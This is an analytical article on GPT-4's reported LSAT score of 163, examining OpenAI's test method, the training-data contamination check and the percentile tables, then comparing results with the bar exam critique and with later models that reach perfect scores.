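# GPT-4's reported LSAT score of 163 (2023)

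## How OpenAI gave GPT-4 the LSAT

In March 2023 the AI company OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and published its results on a few dozen exams meant for people, including the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an entrance exam for US law schools. OpenAI reported a score of 163, higher than about 88 percent of human test takers. GPT-3.5, the older model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, got 149, around the 40th percentile. Newer models have since scored 180, the maximum. Nearly all public information about how OpenAI obtained GPT-4's score comes from a few tables and an appendix in the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

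### The exam and the two models

The LSAT tests reading and reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) writes and scores it. In 2023 the scored part had three 35-minute sections of multiple-choice questions, each of a different type, which the council describes in LSAC's *Types of LSAT Questions*. Reading comprehension questions follow long, dense passages. Analytical reasoning questions, which test takers call logic games, set out a few rules (seven speakers, say, some of whom cannot follow others) and ask what must or could be true. LSAC dropped the logic games in August 2024. Logical reasoning questions each concern a short argument, as in this invented example:

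> A city halved its bus fares last spring. Over the following year the number of bus passengers rose by a fifth. The transport office concludes that the lower fares attracted the new passengers. Which one of the following, if true, most weakens this conclusion?
>
> (A) The buses carried more passengers ten years ago.
> (B) Some passengers still find the fares too high.
> (C) The city's main commuter railway closed for repairs last spring.
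> (D) Several nearby cities charge even lower fares.
> (E) The bus service loses money.

The answer is (C), because the closed railway offers another explanation for the new passengers.

The raw score is the number of correct answers. According to LSAC, all questions count equally and it doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. LSAC then converts the raw score to a scaled score between 120 and 180. Versions of the test, called forms, vary slightly in length and difficulty, so LSAC adjusts the conversion for each form through a statistical procedure called equating, which makes a 163 on one form comparable to a 163 on another. The average scaled score for 2022–23 was just under 152, according to *LSAT Performance With Regional, Gender, Racial and Ethnic, Repeater, and Disability Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2024). Test takers also receive a percentile rank, the percentage of test takers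 with lower scores over the previous three testing years.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are both large language models. OpenAI first trained them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, and then adjusted them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of the model's answers steer further training. In OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the web page that announced the new model, the company described GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of its rebuilt training system a year earlier. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, as Capelouto (2023), in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, reported the next day. Unlike its predecessor, GPT-4 could take images as input as well as text, and OpenAI ran many of the exams both ways:

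| Model | LSAT score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 163 | ~88th |
| GPT-4 without images | 161 | ~83rd |
| GPT-3.5 | 149 | ~40th |

Image input was not yet open to the public when GPT-4 launched in March 2023, so the 161 better reflects the version people could use than the 163 listed first in the row.

### Which LSAT it was

OpenAI took its exams from recent official past papers or from practice exams in commercial study books for 2022–2023. On the launch page, OpenAI said it used public tests for the science and mathematics olympiads and the free-response parts of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, and bought practice exams for the rest. The LSAT questions very probably came from one of these books, but OpenAI did not name the book or the test form.

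OpenAI's breakdown of results lists 100 questions for the LSAT, but the official test of the time was shorter. Kelly and Morgan list 23 analytical reasoning questions, 25 or 26 logical reasoning questions and 27 reading questions, or 75 or 76 in all. The official tests from 2021–22 to 2023–24 in LSAC's *LSAT Disclosed Tests* likewise have three scored sections each. Until May 2020 the LSAT had four. Ping, in *Raw LSAT Score v. Scaled LSAT Score*, a guide on a test-preparation site, puts the length of those older tests at about 100 or 101 questions. OpenAI therefore probably used an older test or a practice exam in the same format. However, a book that reproduced the newer test with its unscored trial section would also have roughly 100 questions, so the count is not conclusive.

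One well-known form can be excluded. The June 2007 LSAT, which Ping uses as a worked example, had exactly 100 questions, but 72 correct answers earned only 156 on it, and a 163 took at least 83. GPT-4 got its 163 with 76. Whatever form OpenAI used had a more generous conversion, which normally goes with harder questions.

Because LSAT scores are equated across forms, using an older form does not by itself make a score easier or harder to get, but the mix of questions differs. Logic games made up 23 percent of the June 2007 test and about 30 percent of the test in 2022–23, so a model weak at them would miss fewer questions on the older test. OpenAI published no results by section, so outsiders cannot tell whether this helped GPT-4. An older exam has also had more time to spread across the internet and into training data.

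### From question to answer

OpenAI obtained its multiple-choice exams in pairs. It used one exam of each pair to adjust its prompts and settings, then ran the model once on the other, held-out exam for the final score. This guards against a common fault in AI testing, where researchers tune their method on the same questions they use for the reported score. But a single run doesn't show how much the score would vary if the model took the same exam again.

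OpenAI used a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several solved examples before the question it has to answer. The company published a sample prompt, for AP Art History. It starts with the words "ANSWER KEY", followed by five problems, each with a paragraph of explanation and a sentence that gives the correct letter. The new problem comes last, and the model has to write the explanation. OpenAI did not publish the LSAT prompt, but it presumably looked much the same, with worked examples from a similar exam.

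GPT-4 then wrote one explanation for each question. OpenAI set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to 0.3. A model always picks the most likely next word at 0 and usually does at 0.3, so two runs at 0.3 can diverge and end in different answers. The sample prompt also caps the explanation at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or somewhat under 400 English words. If the same cap applied to the LSAT, GPT-4 could reason in writing before it answered, but had little room to work through a long logic game.

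The last step differed between GPT-4, which scored 163, and GPT-3.5, which scored 149. For GPT-4's LSAT runs, OpenAI took the answer letter directly from the explanation. For GPT-3.5, it fed the explanation back to the model and asked for a letter in a second step, at temperature 0. OpenAI attributed the difference to mismatched code that it noticed only after the tests, and believed the effect was minimal. That seems reasonable. The second step produces a letter even when an explanation ends without one, so if anything it should have helped GPT-3.5, and a gap of 14 scaled points is hard to attribute to this difference.

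OpenAI wrote of its exams that "we simulate the conditions and scoring of the real exam". This is only loosely true of the LSAT. OpenAI mentions no time limit in the appendix, while human test takers have 35 minutes per section, or about 80 seconds per question, including reading the passages. Test takers also do not get worked solutions during the exam, though most will have studied some beforehand. OpenAI left out the writing sample, but LSAC does not score it. More seriously, OpenAI does not explain in the appendix how it converted 76 correct answers to a score of 163, though it does explain its conversions for the SAT, the GRE and the AP exams.

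No one outside OpenAI could repeat the test exactly. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice questions on a version of GPT-4 from March 1, 2023. The version it released to outside developers was dated March 14 and accepted only text, and OpenAI committed to supporting it only until June.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

LSAT questions circulate in books, courses and online forums. If a question was in a model's training data, the model might reproduce the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams, but it did check the training data for exam questions.

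The method was simple. OpenAI stripped all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and from the training text, so that only letters and numbers remained. From each question it picked three strings of 50 characters at random. If any of the three appeared anywhere in the training text, the question counted as contaminated. OpenAI published the results as percentages, from which the number of questions follows:

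| LSAT questions | Number | Answered correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match in the training data | 39 | 25 | 64.10% |
| No match | 61 | 51 | 83.61% |
| Whole exam | 100 | 76 | 76.00% |

GPT-4 did worse on the questions it might have seen in training. From the 61 questions with no match in the training data, OpenAI extrapolated a full-exam score of 169, around the 97th percentile (167 for the version without images). OpenAI's rule was to report the lower of the extrapolated and actual scores for each exam, so it reported the actual score of 163 for the LSAT.

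GPT-4 did nearly 20 percentage points worse on the questions that the check found in its training data. If its score came mainly from memory, it should have done better on those questions, so the check is evidence against the simplest worry, that GPT-4 had memorized the answers. But the size of the gap is odd, because seeing a question in training should not make it harder. If GPT-4 were equally good at both groups, a standard test for two proportions gives about a 3 percent chance of a gap that wide. (The test treats all questions as independent, which questions about the same passage are not.) The most likely explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of question.

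There is a plausible way for that to happen. On the June 2007 form, half of the 100 questions came in sets that shared a reading passage or logic game. OpenAI's check used the question and its context but ignored the answers, and in some cases the answer options too. A reading passage is far longer than the question below it, so the three random strings would nearly always fall in the passage. LSAC adapts passages from published books and articles. If the training data included the original article, a whole set of questions could count as contaminated even if the model had never seen any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that its method produces false matches. If the 39 matches came mostly from reading and logic game sets, the other 61 would be mostly short logical reasoning questions, which GPT-4 may have found easier. There is no breakdown by section to show whether this is right.

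The check can also miss real contamination. OpenAI noted that a small difference in wording is enough to prevent an exact match, so the check would miss a forum post that paraphrases a question and explains the answer. It can miss partial copies too. If the training data contained one continuous half of a question's text, all three strings would fall outside that half about one time in eight. OpenAI also did not search the data from the later RLHF training, where it considered a match unlikely because that dataset is so much smaller.

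If GPT-4 had answered all the matched questions from memory, and would otherwise have guessed among the five options, then without that memory it would have got about 8 of the 39 right instead of 25, and about 59 right on the whole exam instead of 76. This is an extreme case, and nothing in the data suggests that it happened, but it shows that 39 percent is a large share of an exam to be unsure about. OpenAI's general conclusion that contamination had very little effect on its results fits most of the other exams better than the LSAT, where removing the matched questions moved the score by six points.

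There is more reason to doubt the 169 than the 163. A conversion chart applies to a complete form of the test, because equating adjusts for the difficulty of the whole form. With 39 questions removed, perhaps the harder ones, the chart no longer fits the questions that remain.

Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024), in *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, nevertheless relied on the higher figure. They averaged GPT-4's percentiles for uncontaminated questions on the LSAT, the GRE verbal section and the SAT reading and writing section, and got 96.3. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 understands difficult texts better than the students who sit these exams. The LSAT result is weak evidence for this, since the 97th percentile covers logical reasoning and logic games as well as reading.

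They also ran a more relevant test of their own. In May 2024 they gave GPT-4, through Microsoft's Copilot, 14 reading questions from an LSAT practice test and asked it to justify each answer. It got all 14 right. One question, about a passage on the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip trade, asked for the closest analogy to someone who buys a rare bulb at a very high price and later sells a bulb of the same variety cheaply. GPT-4 chose a publisher who pays a fortune for a novel and then sells copies at a price nearly anyone can afford, and explained that the original bulb, like the novel, yields many cheap descendants. An answer like that is hard to produce by matching words. But the practice test was available online with the test maker's explanations, and the researchers did not check whether GPT-4 had trained on it. Fourteen questions is also a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of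 84 percent would get them all right about one time in eleven.

GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every multiple-choice question in OpenAI's test. Shultz and colleagues misread this. They wrote that OpenAI had not asked for justifications, and so considered their own test, which did, more demanding.

### Human feedback and the missing pictures

OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice questions to the base model, GPT-4 before RLHF. It got 67 percent right on the LSAT, and the finished model got 72 percent. Across all the exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the finished model 74.0 percent, and OpenAI concluded that the ability to pass exams comes mainly from the first stage of training. The LSAT result is compatible with that, because five percentage points is a modest gain. On some other exams, such as SAT Math, the finished model did worse than the base model.

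The 72 percent differs from the 76 percent in the contamination table, and OpenAI does not comment on the difference. The lower figure almost certainly comes from the test without images, where 72 correct answers gave a score of 161, and the higher one from the test with images, where 76 gave 163. The GRE Quantitative results differ in the same way. OpenAI calculated GRE scores by multiplying accuracy by 40 and adding 130. The comparison with the base model lists the finished GPT-4's accuracy as 67.5 percent, which gives 157, its reported score without images. The contamination table lists 82.5 percent, which gives 163, its score with images.

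The LSAT is almost entirely text, but OpenAI's copy may have included a few images, perhaps diagrams in the logic games. OpenAI lists the exams whose multiple-choice sections contained no images, and the LSAT is not among them. In the runs without images, OpenAI replaced each picture with a label containing a meaningless file name, so GPT-4 had to partly guess on any question that depended on a picture. OpenAI does not say how many LSAT questions this affected.

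Chance could explain the gap just as well. On three exams that OpenAI lists as having no images, GPT-4's score also changed by a question or two between the runs in the two tables: 96 and 95 correct out of 100 in AP Psychology, 23 and 24 out of 45 in AP English Language, and 38 and 40 out of 55 in AP English Literature. The LSAT difference of four in 100 is not much larger. A second text-only run would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but OpenAI's practice was to run each held-out exam only once.

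## What the 88th percentile means

OpenAI converted GPT-4's 76 correct answers to a score of 163, and that score to the "~88th" percentile, without giving a source for either conversion. The first conversion depends on how hard the questions were, and the second depends on who else took the test and in which years.

### From 76 correct answers to 163

Without images, GPT-4 scored 161, almost certainly by answering 72 questions correctly. Four more correct answers therefore added two scaled points and moved the model from the 83rd to the 88th percentile. In this range, one question is worth about half a scaled point and more than one percentile point.

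Like the June 2007 form, the October 2005 form had a stricter conversion. According to the test-preparation company PowerScore, a 160 on that 100-question form required 77 correct answers, so GPT-4's 76 would have earned at most 159. InGenius Prep's *LSAT Score Converstion Table* (2024) lists 79 correct answers as the requirement for a 163.

OpenAI's conversion is more generous than these, but not implausible. At half a point per question, a 165 on its form would have taken about 80 correct answers, or 20 mistakes. The October 2005 form allowed 16 mistakes for a 165. The most generous forms on record, all from the 1990s, allowed 23, according to BARBRI's *Correct and Incorrect Answers Counts*.

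A generous conversion chart does not inflate the score if it belongs to the form that GPT-4 took, because it compensates for harder questions. But if OpenAI applied a general-purpose chart to questions from a different test, the chart was not adjusted for the difficulty of those questions, and the 163 could be several points off.

### Which years the percentile comes from

OpenAI wrote that its percentiles came from the most recent score distributions available for each exam. It cited sources for the SAT, the GRE, the AP exams and others, but none for the LSAT. LSAC's official LSAT table covers three testing years. LSAC updates the percentiles by the end of each July, according to its *LSAT Scoring*, so the newest table in March 2023 was probably the one for 2019–22.

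OpenAI's figures look different from that table. They include five LSAT percentiles, three for the reported scores and two for the extrapolated scores of 167 and 169. The preparation site Lawschooli reproduces several older LSAC tables. The newer tables below come from LSAC itself, including its *LSAT Percentiles* for 2022–25 and *LSAT Percentile Table* for 2023–26.

| Percentage of scores below | 149 | 161 | 163 | 167 | 169 |
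|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | 40 | 83 | 88 | 95 | 97 |
| 2005–08 | 40.0 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| 2007–10 | 40.3 | 83.4 | 88.1 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| 2008–11 | 40.3 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 96.6 |
| 2009–12 | 40.2 | 82.5 | 87.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Labelled 2018–19 | 39.4 | 82.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 | 96.8 |
| Labelled 2019–20 | 36.3 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 95.9 |
| 2021–24 | 35.5 | 77.6 | 83.1 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
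| 2022–25 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| 2023–26 | 33.2 | 74.2 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 93.0 |

Only one of Lawschooli's seven columns, the one for 2007–10, matches all five of OpenAI's figures after rounding. This suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI used that table. The 2008–11 column differs on only one figure, giving 94 instead of 95, and Lawschooli has no columns for the tables between 2009–12 and 2018–19, one of which might also match. The evidence that OpenAI's percentiles were out of date is much stronger, because every table from 2019–20 onwards gives lower figures for all five.

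OpenAI may have taken the score and the percentile from the same source, though this is a guess. Preparation companies print charts that list correct answers, scaled scores and percentiles side by side. Kaplan's *LSAT Raw Score Conversion*, for example, puts 149 at the 40th percentile and 160 at the 80th for an older test with four scored sections. If OpenAI took the questions from a study book, a chart in the same book could have listed percentiles from years before.

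A 163 was probably at about the 83rd percentile when GPT-4 came out. This estimate comes from the 2021–24 table, which puts 163 at 83.1 and should be close to the 2019–22 table because the two share a testing year and cover similar scores. Weighted by the number of test takers, the yearly averages in Kelly and Morgan's *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (2026) come to 152.1 for 2019–22 and 151.9 for 2021–24. By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5's 149 was at about the 35th or 36th percentile, so OpenAI overstated both percentiles by four or five points.

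The percentile of a 163 has kept falling since, to 80 in the latest table. A larger share of test takers now scores that high, although a 163 is no easier to get, because LSAC equates its forms. The average rose from 150.9 in 2018–19 to 152.7 in 2024–25, and the standard deviation grew from 10.05 to 10.96. On a bell curve with these values, the share of test takers below 163 would drop from about 87 to about 82 percent, and the higher average would account for roughly two thirds of the drop.

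### Scores, people and applicants

LSAC's percentile rank is a percentage of scores, not people, so someone who takes the LSAT three times within the period counts three times. In the 2022–23 testing year, LSAC gave about 132,000 tests to 96,000 people. Of those people, 48.3 percent were repeat test takers, as Kelly and Morgan reported in their earlier edition, and first-timers scored about two points lower on average.

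Repeat test takers therefore make the comparison group somewhat stronger. If LSAC ranked GPT-4 only against first-time test takers, its 163 would probably be two or three percentile points higher. That might be the fairer comparison because GPT-4 took the held-out exam once, but its prompt included worked LSAT solutions, so the test was not entirely new to it.

Law school applicants are a stronger group than LSAT takers as a whole. According to LSD.Law's *Understanding your LSAT Score* (2023), about 100,000 people take the LSAT each year but only about 70,000 apply, and people with very low scores often don't. The site ranked US and Canadian applicants for 2021 and 2022 by their highest scores. About 74.5 percent had a best score below 163, and about 68 percent had one below 161, the score GPT-4 got without images. (The site's table lists 77.65 percent for 163 because it includes applicants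 who scored exactly 163.)

GPT-4 scored higher than about five in six LSAT results of its time, but only about three in four applicants. The comparison with applicants is the relevant one for judging how competitive a 163 is in law school admissions. It is a little unfair to GPT-4 as a measure of ability, because GPT-4 had one attempt while many applicants could pick the best of several.

### How precise a 163 is

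Even for a person, a single LSAT score is an estimate. LSAC measures this uncertainty with the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a reported score and the score the same person would get on a test without measurement error. According to LSAC's *What Is a Score Band?*, a leaflet revised in 2006, the standard error is about 2.6 scaled points and very stable across test dates. LSAC adds it to and subtracts it from the reported score to get a score band, which contains the test taker's actual proficiency in about 68 percent of cases.

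For a score of 163, the band runs from about 160 to 166, or from the 71st to the 87th percentile in the 2023–26 table. Doubling the standard error gives a 95 percent confidence band from about 158 to 168, or from the 64th to the 91st percentile. The two GPT-4 scores of 161 and 163 are within each other's bands.

LSAC estimated this error from people, and it may not fit a language model. The figure reflects how consistently people perform across the questions of a form. A model may perform less evenly across question types, for instance well on short arguments and poorly on logic games, and its score would then depend more on the mix of questions. It may also have seen parts of one form in training but not of another, and its answers can change between runs on identical questions. Models do not get tired or nervous, but LSAC leaves such influences, along with health and motivation, out of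 the band.

The margin of error can also be estimated without human data. If the 100 questions were a random sample of all possible LSAT questions, the standard error of the number correct would be the square root of 100 × 0.76 × 0.24, or about 4.3 questions. One standard error either side of GPT-4's 76 correct answers is roughly 72 to 80, which at half a point per question is a score of 161 to 165. This margin of about two points is close to LSAC's 2.6. It is probably a little too small, because answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together.

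Both estimates cover only random variation in the questions and answers. They don't account for a wrong conversion chart or contamination, either of which could shift the score in one direction.

### The 90th percentile on the bar exam

OpenAI's most famous exam result for GPT-4 was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers used in many US states. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that percentile far too high for most purposes.

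OpenAI gave no source for the bar exam percentile either, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish an official table. Collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX center had run the exam. A footnote in a draft of their paper, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz et al., 2023), mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam, on which GPT-4 approached the 90th percentile. Martínez looked for charts that would give this result and found one for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. The Illinois chart for July puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

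Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time test takers. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, took its average from official data (287.6), and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, he removed all scores below 270, the most common passing mark. He also ranked the two halves of the exam separately:

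| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July test takers | ~68th | ~86th | ~48th |
| First-time test takers | ~62nd | ~79th | ~42nd |
| Those who passed | ~45th | ~69th | ~15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the comparison with people who passed, but the 45th is the better figure for GPT-4's 298, because his detailed table lists a score of 300 at the 48th percentile and 290 at the 31st. The last two rows depend on his assumptions about the shape and width of the curve. The July figure, which is already more than 20 percentile points below OpenAI's, does not.

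He also checked the score itself by running the multiple-choice part 50 more times. GPT-4 got 75.6 percent right on average, almost the same as the 75.7 percent Katz and colleagues had found. He had more doubts about the essay grading. Katz and colleagues had compared the essays with good sample answers from Maryland, without using the official rubric. The graders were lawyers but did not report any training in grading bar exams.

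Katz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Martínez. In their defence, they documented their scoring carefully, compared GPT-4 mainly with the average test taker, and mentioned the percentile only in passing. They also had independent lawyers grade blinded samples. It was OpenAI that put "the top 10% of test takers" in the abstract of its report.

Some of the criticism of the bar exam percentile also applies to the LSAT, because OpenAI gave no source for either percentile and both depended on the choice of comparison group. OpenAI wrote that it reported the lower end of percentile ranges "to be conservative", but the lower end of a range from an outdated table can still be too high. Martínez also found that GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right when it was only asked to answer the question, and 79.5 percent with a tailored prompt that included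 solved examples. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. OpenAI gave GPT-4 solved examples for the LSAT too, so a user who pasted in only the questions might have seen a score lower than 163.

Other parts of Martínez's critique of the bar exam percentile do not apply to the LSAT. LSAC publishes an official table, so anyone can look up the percentile for a 163 without modeling the distribution. The LSAT score includes no essays, and repeat takers raise the standard on the LSAT, whereas they lower it on the February bar exam. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports another point that Martínez made at a New York State Bar Association event. People only need to pass the bar exam, so they have little reason to aim for the highest possible score. LSAT takers do have a reason, because law schools prefer higher scores. The LSAT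 percentile therefore compares GPT-4 with people who were mostly trying as hard as they could.

The correction is larger for the bar exam than for the LSAT. On the bar exam, a better comparison group lowers GPT-4's percentile rank from the 90th to between the 45th and the 68th. On the LSAT, its rank falls from the 88th to about the 83rd with a percentile table from the right years, and to about the 75th among applicants.

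### Why use percentiles at all?

The scaled score is more stable than the percentile because LSAC designed it to mean the same thing from year to year. A one-point gain also changes the percentile more in the middle of the scale than near the top. In the 2023–26 table, moving from 152 to 153 raises the percentile by 3.6 points, while moving from 174 to 175 raises it by only half a point.

Few people outside US law schools know whether 163 is a good score, but most understand what it means to do better than 80 or 88 out of 100 test takers. The choice of percentile table hardly affects the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are 48 percentile points apart in the 2007–10 table and 47 in the 2023–26 table.

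## The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and later models

GPT-4 scored 163, which was 14 points higher than GPT-3.5's 149 and 48 percentile points higher by OpenAI's figures. Human scores have a standard deviation of 10 to 11 points, so the gain is about 1.4 standard deviations, or 1.3 using the wider spread of recent years.

Measurement error can't explain the 14-point gain from GPT-3.5's 149 to GPT-4's 163. The standard error is 2.6 points for one score and about 3.7 for the difference between two, so the gain is nearly four standard errors. GPT-3.5 could not process images, so a fairer comparison is with the 161 that GPT-4 got without them. That reduces the gain to 12 scaled points, which is still more than three standard errors, and 43 percentile points.

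A gain in percentile equals the share of test takers between the two scores, so it depends on where those scores fall on the scale. In the 2023–26 table, the step from GPT-3.5's 149 to GPT-4's 163 covers 47 percent of scores. Another 14 scaled points would take a model to 177, but only 20 percent of scores are 163 or higher, so its percentile could rise by 20 points at most. GPT-3.5 started just below the middle, where scores are densest and a 14-point gain raises the percentile most.

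The cause of the gain is unknown. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. It correctly forecast from much smaller models how well GPT-4 would predict the next word in a body of computer code, so that part of its performance followed from scale, but it published no such forecast for exams. It also gave no contamination figures for GPT-3.5, whose training data may have contained more or less of the test than GPT-4's. The changes between the models did not raise every score. Both got 4 out of 6 on GRE Writing and 2 out of 5 on each of the two AP English exams.

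### Results by question type

A total score does not show which questions a model got right. Before GPT-4, researchers looked at the three LSAT question types separately because they built a different program for each. *From LSAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system. For logic games, one program extracted the participants, positions and rules from the text, turned the rules into small functions, generated every arrangement the rules allowed, and chose the answer that fitted best. For logical reasoning, another program extracted logical statements, worked out what followed from them and passed the result to a language model. For reading comprehension, the researchers used a language model they had first trained on English exams for Chinese school students.

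These programs were trained on thousands of past LSAT questions. The whole system got 56.8 percent right, which was converted to a score of 151. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, scored two points lower than this specialized system, and GPT-4 scored twelve points higher than it.

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on 1,000 LSAT questions from 1991 to 2016. The questions came from the same collection that Wang and colleagues had used, and apparently from the same test set, so the results are almost directly comparable with theirs. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. OpenAI's models were given no worked examples. The model text-davinci-003 is a version of GPT-3.5 for developers.

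| Question type | 2021 system | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic games (230 questions) | 30.9 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 35.2 |
| Logical reasoning (510) | 63.5 | 47.5 | 52.6 | 80.6 |
| Reading comprehension (260) | 69.1 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 85.9 |

For comparison, Zhong and colleagues put the average human test taker at 56 percent and the top 1 percent at 91 percent. They estimated both figures from total scores, so they are the same for all three question types and do not show how well people do on logic games.

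On logic games, the two older models scored barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4 scored clearly above that but still got nearly two out of three questions wrong. Asking it to think step by step did not help (34.4 percent), and neither did five worked examples (33.9 percent), although the examples raised its logical reasoning score to 85.9 percent. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens, four times the limit in OpenAI's sample prompt, so a lack of space probably did not hold GPT-4 back on the games.

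These results fit OpenAI's own. On a 100-question test with the same mix as the June 2007 form (50 logical reasoning questions, 27 reading questions and 23 logic game questions), GPT-4's accuracies in the table would give about 72 correct answers, or about 74 with worked examples. OpenAI counted 72 without images and 76 with them. GPT-4's performance on the test it scored 163 on was therefore probably very uneven across question types. If it got 8 of 23 logic game questions right in OpenAI's test, the games account for 15 of its 24 mistakes, and it answered 68 of the other 77 questions correctly. A person could reach the same total by getting about three quarters of each section right.

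The gain over the previous model was also uneven. On the same 100-question mix, GPT-4 would get about 22 more questions right than ChatGPT, including 14 more in logical reasoning but only two or three more in logic games.

The breakdown also helps explain a puzzling result in OpenAI's contamination check, in which GPT-4 correctly answered 64 percent of the questions with a match in its training data and 84 percent of the rest. Logic games among the matched questions can explain the gap, but reading questions cannot, because GPT-4 was good at them. If the 39 matches consisted of all 23 logic game questions and 16 reading questions, the accuracies in the table would give 56 percent on the matched questions and 82 percent on the others.

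### Claude 3, o1 and the end of logic games

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, a year after GPT-4, lists LSAT scores for three new models: 161 for Claude 3 Opus, the most capable, 158.3 for Sonnet and 156.3 for Haiku. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic named the test forms. It averaged the scaled scores from three official practice tests, dated November 2019 and May 2020, and took its worked examples from two others.

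Averaging over three tests reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points, if LSAC's figure for human test takers also applies to models. But GPT-4's score has the full error of a single test, so its two-point lead over Opus does not show that it was better. Even Haiku, the cheapest of the three, beat GPT-3.5 by seven points.

The next jump came with reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI announced one such model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 improved steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per question. On a mathematics exam for strong high school students, it solved 74 percent of the problems, against 12 percent for GPT-4o, a newer version of GPT-4. A week after the announcement, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, reported in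 *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* that o1 got almost all LSAT questions right. Using past LSAT data, the group itself estimated that this put o1 in the 98th or 99th percentile.

By then LSAC had changed the test, replacing the logic games with a second scored section of logical reasoning in August 2024. *LSAT scraps 'logic games' section, adds more logical reasoning* (Hill, 2023) had reported the change in October 2023. The new format leaves out the type of question GPT-4 was worst at and has twice as many of the type on which it had improved most.

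### Perfect scores

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models from 2025 on the LSAT of April 2025, which LSAC has since disclosed. It has 50 logical reasoning and 27 reading questions. The training data of all eight models ended before that month, so they could not have learned the answers from it. Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older practice tests. In the results below, the prompt simply asked for the answer:

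| Model | Correct out of 77 (April 2025) | Older questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 43 | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 41 | 63.2% |

On this form, 76 correct answers still convert to the maximum score of 180, so four of the eight models reached it. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered every question correctly, which Ku calls the first documented case of a language model doing so on a disclosed LSAT.

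Ku repeated the test with two other prompts. One told the model to act as an expert LSAT instructor and work through the answer options methodically, and the other allowed only a single letter as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 got all 77 questions right with both prompts, while Kimi dropped to 76 and 74. Luck plays a large part in a perfect run. At its accuracy on the older questions, Kimi would get 77 out of 77 about one time in nine. By the same calculation, three or four of the six larger models' 18 runs should have been perfect, and three were. Five of the models answered 97 to 99 percent of more than a thousand questions correctly, which is better evidence of their ability than any single perfect score.

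The older questions may have been in the training data, but this seems to have made little difference. Three of the six larger models did better on the new test than on the old questions, and the other three did at most 2.5 percentage points worse. This comparison is a more convincing check than OpenAI's search for matching text because it does not depend on finding copies.

On the April 2025 test, neither the wording of the prompt nor the order of the answer options significantly affected the larger models' accuracy. GPT-4 was more sensitive to its prompt, at least in Martínez's bar exam runs. Ku also had each model answer every question five times and took the most common answer. Ku describes the larger models' errors as deterministic, meaning a model gives the same wrong answer each time. That fits the April 2025 test, but on the older questions, taking the most common answer corrected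 18 of GPT-5's 28 errors.

### How much the chain of thought matters

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, allow users to turn off the chain of thought. On the April 2025 test, turning it off reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 98.7 to 93.5 percent (four questions) and Claude's from 98.7 to 90.9 percent (six questions). Four questions is too few to rule out chance, but the larger set confirms the effect, with GPT-5 falling from 98.8 to 95.5 percent and Claude from 97.9 to 95.4 percent. Nearly all of Claude's loss was in logical reasoning.

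The experiment may understate the value of written reasoning, because the simplest prompt did not forbid reasoning in the visible reply. A model without a separate chain of thought could still work through the question there before answering.

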